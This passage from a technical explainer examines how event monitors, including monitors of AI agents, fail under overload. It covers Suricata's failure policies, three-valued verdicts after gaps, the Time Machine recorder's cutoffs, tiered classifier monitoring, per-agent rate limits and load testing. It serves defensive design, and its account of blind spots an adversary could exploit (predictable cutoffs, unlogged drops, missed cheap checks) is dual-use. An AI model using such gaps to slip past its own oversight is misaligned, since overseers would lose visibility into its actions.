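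How well blocking individual connections works depends on how the monitor divides its memory. Suricata's connections share memory limits, so when a limit is reached, the policy applies to whichever connection needs memory next. If 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 hostile connections arrive each second while the table is full, about half the refusals affect legitimate users. When Suricata has no room for a new connection's record, it can apply its policy only to individual packets. Blocking individual connections is much better than halting the machine, but only a per-source memory budget reserves room for other sources.

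One failure policy can also trigger another. If Suricata drops one packet because memory is full, the packets that follow may look like a connection the monitor joined halfway through, which triggers a second policy. Operators should therefore test their settings together.

Suricata also has a milder way of failing open, in which it stops checking a connection against its rules but keeps reassembling and logging the traffic. A violation would get through, but investigators could find it later.

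### Verdicts after a gap

A monitor that has lost events still has to report on the ones it received. After a gap in the record, a result of "safe" may be wrong, and "unknown" is often the accurate result.

*Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) describes a monitor that works this way. It receives messages from the parts of a distributed system that can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Each condition in a rule is true, false or unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.

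Suppose a program opens a public file, does something that the monitor misses, and then sends data out. The send breaks the confidential-file rule if the program read the confidential file at any earlier point.

| Event 1 | Event 2 | Was the file read before the send? | Verdict on the send |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens a public file | missing | false or unknown = unknown | unknown |
| reads the confidential file | missing | true or unknown = true | violation |
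| opens a public file | arrives late: a read of the confidential file | false or true = true | violation |
| opens a public file | arrives late: something harmless | false or false = false | allowed |

A monitor that keeps only one bit for "file read" would allow the send in the first row, because the bit has the same value whether no read took place or the monitor missed the read.

Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap can turn "unknown" into a definite verdict but never reverses a definite one. The monitor can therefore report the violation in the second row immediately, whereas a reordering buffer would wait for the missing event.

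#### Knowing that something is missing

All this depends on the monitor being able to detect the gap. In the design by Basin and colleagues, each component numbers its messages, so the monitor can infer that message 2 is missing if it has received only 1 and 3, and that nothing happened between 1 and 2 if it has received both. Components also send "alive" messages when they have had nothing to report for a while, so that the monitor can distinguish an idle component from a crashed one.

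Events must be numbered before the point where they can be lost. If an operating system numbered only the records that fitted into the buffer, dropped records would leave no gap in the sequence. Basin and colleagues also assume that the components are trustworthy. Against an adversary, the kernel or the tool server must therefore assign the numbers, rather than the program or agent being monitored.

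The design also handles restarts well. A restarted monitor starts as if it had received no messages, so it reports "unknown" until it has more information, and any definite verdict it gives is still correct. If it saved earlier messages to disk, it can replay them in any order to recover some of the missing information.

Keeping track of its own gaps makes a monitor slower and increases its memory use, so it can be easier to overload. On a desktop computer, the prototype could handle hundreds of events a second for rules that compare data such as customers' names, and several thousand for simpler rules. MonPoly, an earlier tool that needs its events in order, was up to about 1,000 times as fast on some of the rules, although it had also been optimised much more. The prototype used less than 100 MB when messages were only slightly out of order but almost 1 GB in some tests with more disorder,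 partly because messages arrived faster than it could process them.

"Unknown" can also last a long time. The confidential-file rule has no time limit, so after one lost event the monitor cannot confirm that any later send by that program is allowed. If it blocks every send it cannot confirm, the program can never send again. A time limit in the rule would eventually end the uncertainty. Otherwise somebody has to recover the missing event from another recording, or restart the program without access to anything it stored earlier.

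#### Estimating what was missed

A probability may be more useful than a plain "unknown". In 2011, Stoller and colleagues proposed *runtime verification with state estimation*, which *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) describes as one of the oldest approaches to monitoring with incomplete observations. Their monitor deliberately skipped some events to save processing time.

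*Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), by Bartocci and Grosu, who worked on the original method, explains how the method fills the gaps. The monitor uses a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model of a program that moves between states nobody can observe directly. Each state has probabilities for the next state and for the events it produces. The monitor learns these probabilities from complete recordings.

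1. While events arrive, the monitor uses them to update its estimate of the program's state.
2. During a gap, it advances the estimate using the model's probabilities alone, allowing for uncertainty about how many events it missed.
3. It applies the rule to the possible events in the gap and calculates the probability of a violation.

Here is a simplified calculation for the first row of the table, with invented numbers. After opening the public file, the program usually reads another public file next, but 2% of the time it reads the confidential one. It sends data immediately after 30% of public reads and 5% of confidential reads. Before the send arrives, the probability that the missing event was a confidential read is 2%. Afterwards it is

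(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.001/0.295, or about 0.3%.

The send makes a violation look less likely, because this program rarely sends anything after reading the confidential file. That inference is reasonable if the program is behaving normally. If an intruder controls it, the estimate could be badly wrong, because recordings of normal behaviour are a poor guide to what an intruder will do. According to *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), earlier state-estimation methods do not give a conservative estimate of risk.

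One improvement is to use a range for each probability. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes models with lower and upper bounds on the probability of each move between states. Suppose the chance of a confidential read is between 2% and 20%, and the chance of a send straight after it is between 5% and 90%. The probability of a violation is then between 0.3% and 43%, and a cautious monitor would act on the higher figure. With no assumptions about the program, the range would be 0–100%, which is the same as "unknown".

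*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which always gives a verdict of true or false with a confidence level. This suits software that needs a yes or no, but showing only the verdict would hide the uncertainty. The method also assumes that the system follows fixed probabilities, and an adversary may not follow them.

Bartocci and Grosu report that the original state estimation calculation often took more than ten times as much processing as monitoring the events themselves. A version that looks up precomputed results is fast, but its tables grow with the desired accuracy. A third version tracks a sample of possible states, and the designer can trade accuracy against time and memory by changing the sample size.

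They also use *peek events*, low-overhead observations of part of the program's state at the end of a gap. For the confidential-file rule, the monitor might check which files the program has open, but it would miss any that the program had already closed.

An overloaded monitor rarely has the resources for such calculations. They seem more useful afterwards, for deciding which gaps investigators should examine first. When an adversary may be involved, "unknown" is the safer answer for verdicts that hold or release an action.

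### Recording now and analysing later

Storing traffic usually takes less processing than analysing it, so a monitor that falls behind can catch up later if a separate recorder has kept a copy. Maier, Sommer and colleagues built such a recorder, the Time Machine, and connected it to Bro (*Enriching Network Security Analysis with Time Travel*, 2008).

The Time Machine was developed at a research laboratory in Berkeley whose traffic averaged 1.5 TB a day, too much to keep in full. The staff had been leaving whole services out of their recordings, including all web traffic. The Time Machine instead keeps the start of every connection, up to a cutoff of typically 10–20 KB. Most connections are short, but a few very long ones make up most of the volume, so a 15 KB cutoff removed more than 90% of the traffic in the live tests.

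| | Munich research network | Berkeley laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space for packets | 2.1 TB | 500 GB |
| How far back the disk reached | 4.3 days on average | more than 15 days at most |
| Memory for recent packets | 750 MB | 150 MB |
| How far back memory reached | 169 seconds on average | 421 seconds on average |
| Packets lost while recording | under 0.04% | under 0.03% |

#### What the cutoff misses

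At three sites, 91–94% of connections were shorter than 10 KB, so the recorder would have kept them whole. This figure is somewhat inflated because more than half of all connections carried no data. Among those that carried data, a 10 KB cutoff would have shortened 14–19%, and a 20 KB cutoff 9–13%.

The Time Machine omits only the end of long connections. If a program sends a large harmless file and then the confidential one in the same connection, the Time Machine has no copy of the confidential file. It does keep the packets that open and close each connection, so investigators can still tell that the connection took place. In one incident, the staff recovered only the first 15 KB of a malicious program that a local computer had downloaded.

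Maier and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of any method that doesn't store everything. They suggest making the cutoff harder to predict, for example by randomising it or varying it between types of traffic. Bro can also lift the recorder's cutoff for a suspicious connection, but this cannot recover data already discarded.

#### Filling gaps from the recording

When Bro detects a missing packet, it can request the whole connection from the Time Machine and analyse it again. If the recorded copy is complete, the second analysis fills the gap. If the copy has the same gap, the packet was probably lost before it reached either system, and Bro reports this. Operators can then tell an overloaded monitor from a fault elsewhere.

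The recorder can also prevent some overloads. In one test, Bro analysed only the requests that browsers sent, and fetched the servers' replies from the recorder for 1% of connections. Its average processor load fell from about 40% to 28%. Bro would miss a violation that appeared only in a reply, unless something in the request or in related traffic caused it to fetch that reply.

Retrieval can be slow. In one test, requests for recent packets in memory took about an eighth of a second on average, but searches of the disk took seconds to minutes. That delay is acceptable for an investigator but often too long for a monitor that holds an action until it has a verdict.

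Floods could also exhaust the Time Machine's memory. It normally tracked about 500,000 connections in Munich, but during some floods the number rose to 3–4 million within 30 seconds. The Time Machine dropped large numbers of packets and eventually used up its host computer's memory. Its budgets limited how many packets it stored but apparently not how many connections it tracked.

### Choosing what to give up

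*Load shedding* means deliberately skipping some work so that the rest gets done properly. *Load Shedding in Network Monitoring Applications* (Barlet-Ros, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2007) points out that monitoring tasks need very different kinds of information and levels of accuracy. A later thesis of the same name describes a system that predicts overload and sheds the excess while keeping each application's accuracy within set bounds. The thesis notes that overload can ruin a monitor's results just when operators need them most.

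When rules depend on history, skipping whole sources, such as programs, is usually better than skipping single events. Suppose a monitor can process only half its events, and a violation consists of a read followed by a send. If the monitor skips events at random, it sees both the read and the send a quarter of the time. If it follows half the programs completely and ignores the others, it catches half the violations. When a detection needs ten events, random skipping catches about 0.1% of violations, and following half the programs still catches about 50%. The monitor can also give definite verdicts for the programs it follows and "unknown" for the rest. It should select programs using a secret, such as the key for a keyed hash, so that an adversary cannot tell which ones it is ignoring.

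An overloaded monitor should give priority to events that change its state, because a missed read affects the verdict on every later send. If its records establish that a program has not read the file, it can skip that program's sends without missing a violation of this rule.

Operators can make part of this choice in advance. Falco's documentation recommends starting with only the system calls that create and end processes, then adding groups such as network connections and file openings, checking for dropped events at each step. If a server drops events when file openings are added, it cannot support the confidential-file rule, and its operators should find that out before they rely on the rule.

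#### Cheap checks before expensive ones

*Tiered monitoring* applies a lightweight check to everything and a more resource-intensive one to whatever the first check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that Anthropic used this method to reduce the overhead of its classifiers, models that look for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%.

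The compute saved depends on how much traffic the lighter check flags. Suppose that check adds 0.5% to the compute needed to run the model (an invented figure), and the full check would add 23% if it examined everything. To keep the total added compute at 1%, only about 2% of the traffic can go to the full check. If the flagged share rises to 10%, the full check has more than four times as much work. It therefore needs its own rule for overload, and probably a limit for each user so that one user's suspicious-looking traffic doesn't delay everyone else's.

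Missed detections also add up across the two checks. If the lightweight check flags 90% of violations and the full check recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. A violation that the lightweight check misses never reaches the full check, and the system does not report the loss.

Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend that companies set the level of monitoring by risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more attention than one summarising meetings. This is sensible, but an agent's risk depends on what it can access. Monitoring of the meeting agent should increase as soon as it gains access to the confidential file.

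They also mention logging one network packet in 1,000 as a useful lesson from cybersecurity. This sampling works for estimating traffic volume, but not for rules about particular events, such as reading and sending the confidential file.

#### Limits on how fast an agent may act

If the monitor can't get faster, operators can limit how much work reaches it. An August 2026 post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) recommends hard limits on an agent's steps and on its calls to each tool, and a check that blocks identical consecutive calls. The post argues that an agent stuck in a loop can use up its budget in seconds, before anybody reacts to an alert.

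Such limits can also guarantee that the monitor keeps up. Suppose a monitor can check 600 calls a minute and serves 20 agents, each limited to an average of 30 calls a minute. Calls then cannot arrive faster on average than the monitor can check them. If each agent may also save up 50 extra calls for busy moments, and all 20 use them at once, the backlog is at most 1,000 calls. The monitor clears these in order, so no call waits more than 100 seconds.

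This holds only if every call takes about the same time to check. If some take 100 times as long as others, the budget should count the monitor's processing time instead of calls. An agent that starts other agents should share its budget with them, or it could multiply its budget by starting more. The main drawback is that a legitimate job with 500 quick calls takes about 15 minutes, even when the other agents are idle.

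CNCF also advises that agents should never wait for the system that records their activity. If that system fails, operators lose the records but the agents keep working. This choice to fail open suits the post's purpose of finding faults and controlling costs. A company that uses the same records to enforce rules would need a different setting for high-risk actions.

### Treating lost events as an alarm

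A monitor should alert operators to lost events as they happen. Falco's sample alert reports one dropped system call among 1,181 events. This may be a good threshold for a small server that is normally quiet.

An alarm that went off whenever the monitor lost any events would produce constant alerts on a busy machine. Falco's documentation describes losses of 1–2% on a small number of busy servers as acceptable. In its sample measurements, a machine with 96 processors handled about 93,000 events a second, so a 1% loss there would be more than 900 events every second. An alarm would be more useful if it compared the loss with the machine's usual level or reported which programs were affected.

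Falco counts dropped events separately for several kinds of system call, including those that open files and make network connections. A monitor could use such counts in its verdicts. If it has lost records of opened files, it cannot rule out that a program read the confidential file.

Suricata records in a connection's log entry which failure policy it applied and why, and keeps counters for each type. It does not log these counters if no failure policy is active, which is the default when Suricata only listens. A monitor also needs reserved space for its overload alarm, because a report sent through the full buffer may be lost along with the events.

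### How the designs compare

The table puts the same four questions to designs from this and earlier sections.

| Design | What goes first | Who bears the loss | Is it visible? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco, with alerts on drops | events that arrive when a buffer is full | any program on the machine | yes, by number and broad type | none |
| Linux Audit, set to panic | the whole machine | everyone | yes | the machine stops once the kernel detects a loss |
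| Suricata, blocking traffic | new or affected connections | whoever needs memory next | yes, in logs and counters | depends on the policy chosen for each kind of failure |
| NoDrop | speed | the thread that produces the records | as a slowdown | no lost records |
| HardLog | speed | every program that makes audited calls | as a slowdown | a maximum delay before records are safe |
| Reassembly with random eviction | speed, then some connections | mostly whoever fills the buffer | as resent data and broken connections | no evictions below a calculable number of hostile hosts |
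| Robust sketch | detail about single events | anyone who needs exact facts | the error bound is known in advance | accuracy within that bound, with high probability |
| Time Machine (Maier and colleagues) | the ends of long connections, then the oldest packets | later investigations | yes, for known cutoffs | a fixed budget for stored packets |
| Three-valued monitor (Basin and colleagues) | definite answers | whoever has to act on "unknown" | yes | later events never reverse a definite verdict |
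| Tiered monitoring | violations that the cheap check misses | whoever those violations harm | no | none |
| Budget for each agent | speed | the busy agent | as a slowdown | a maximum backlog, if checking times are predictable |
| Language model reading a long transcript | accuracy, at an unpredictable length | whoever relies on the verdict | usually not | none |

Most designs with the strongest guarantees give up speed, which they can do because they control the source of the events. A passive monitor lacks that control, but it can still report its losses with little overhead, so an assessor should be wary of any monitor that does not.

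### Testing a monitor under load

A vendor's figure for maximum throughput doesn't reveal how a monitor behaves beyond that point. A load test can measure this directly:

1. Record ordinary traffic from the site where the monitor will run.
2. Insert a known number of violations, such as a program that reads the confidential file and later sends it. Some should come from quiet sources, and the time between read and send should vary.
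3. Run the test at a load the monitor can easily handle, to find its normal detection rate.
4. Raise the load in steps to well beyond the rated capacity, and hold each step long enough to fill the buffers.
5. At each step, record the share of violations detected, the delay before the verdict, and the loss that the monitor itself reports.
6. Return to the original load and check whether detection recovers.

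Maier and colleagues used similar steps to test how many requests the Time Machine could answer. They raised the rate by half a request per second every ten seconds, and it fell behind at about 120 requests per second. It was not capturing traffic during the test, so they caution that it might handle fewer in live use. A load test should therefore run everything the monitor does in normal operation.

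Playing a recording faster is an easy way to raise the load, but it distorts every rule that involves time. For one of their tests, Maier and colleagues used a mode of Bro that inserts pauses to match the original timing. Keeping the original speed and overlaying several recordings with different addresses is probably better, and it also fills the lookup tables more realistically. Testing with artificial events alone can mislead because, according to Falco's documentation, benchmarks can reach very high event rates without drops, while real servers have trouble at much lower rates because of bursts and the nature of the events.

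The number of planted violations limits how precisely the detection rate can be measured. With 200 violations at each step, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 20, the margin is about 22 points, which is too wide to tell many monitors apart. Even if the monitor catches all 200, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

The next table shows invented results for two monitors. When overloaded, Monitor A skips whole sources and reports that it skipped them. Monitor B has a large buffer, drops whatever doesn't fit and doesn't count what it drops. In half of the violations in the last row, the read happened at the highest load and the send happened after the overload had ended.

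| Load, as a share of capacity | A: detected | A: delay | A: reported loss | B: detected | B: delay | B: reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.1 s | 0% | 99% | 0.1 s | 0% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.4 s | 0% | 99% | 0.4 s | 0% |
| 125% | 78% | 1 s | 20% | 41% | 30 s | 0% |
| 150% | 65% | 1 s | 33% | 9% | 60 s | 0% |
| 200% | 49% | 1 s | 50% | 2% | 60 s | 0% |
| back to 50% | 74% | 0.1 s | 25% | 50% | 0.1 s | 0% |

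B is slightly better up to its rated capacity, so a buyer who tested no further would choose it. Under heavier load, A's detection declines gradually and its reported loss rises to match, so only 1–2% of violations are missed without warning. B's detection collapses while its reported loss stays at zero. At double the capacity, B misses 98% of violations, and the only sign operators get is a long delay.

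In the last row, both monitors are back to normal speed, but neither can recover the reads it missed. A returns "unknown" for the programs it skipped, so operators know which ones to investigate. B lets those programs send the file and would keep doing so for as long as they run.

The test should also vary what causes the overload, because a monitor that copes with many sources may fail when one source produces most of the events, or when a few events are very slow to process. Rare failures are easier to simulate. Developers can build Suricata with options that make it act as if a particular packet had been lost or memory had run out at that packet. These options test whether the chosen policy takes effect, but not whether the monitor can still carry it out under heavy load.
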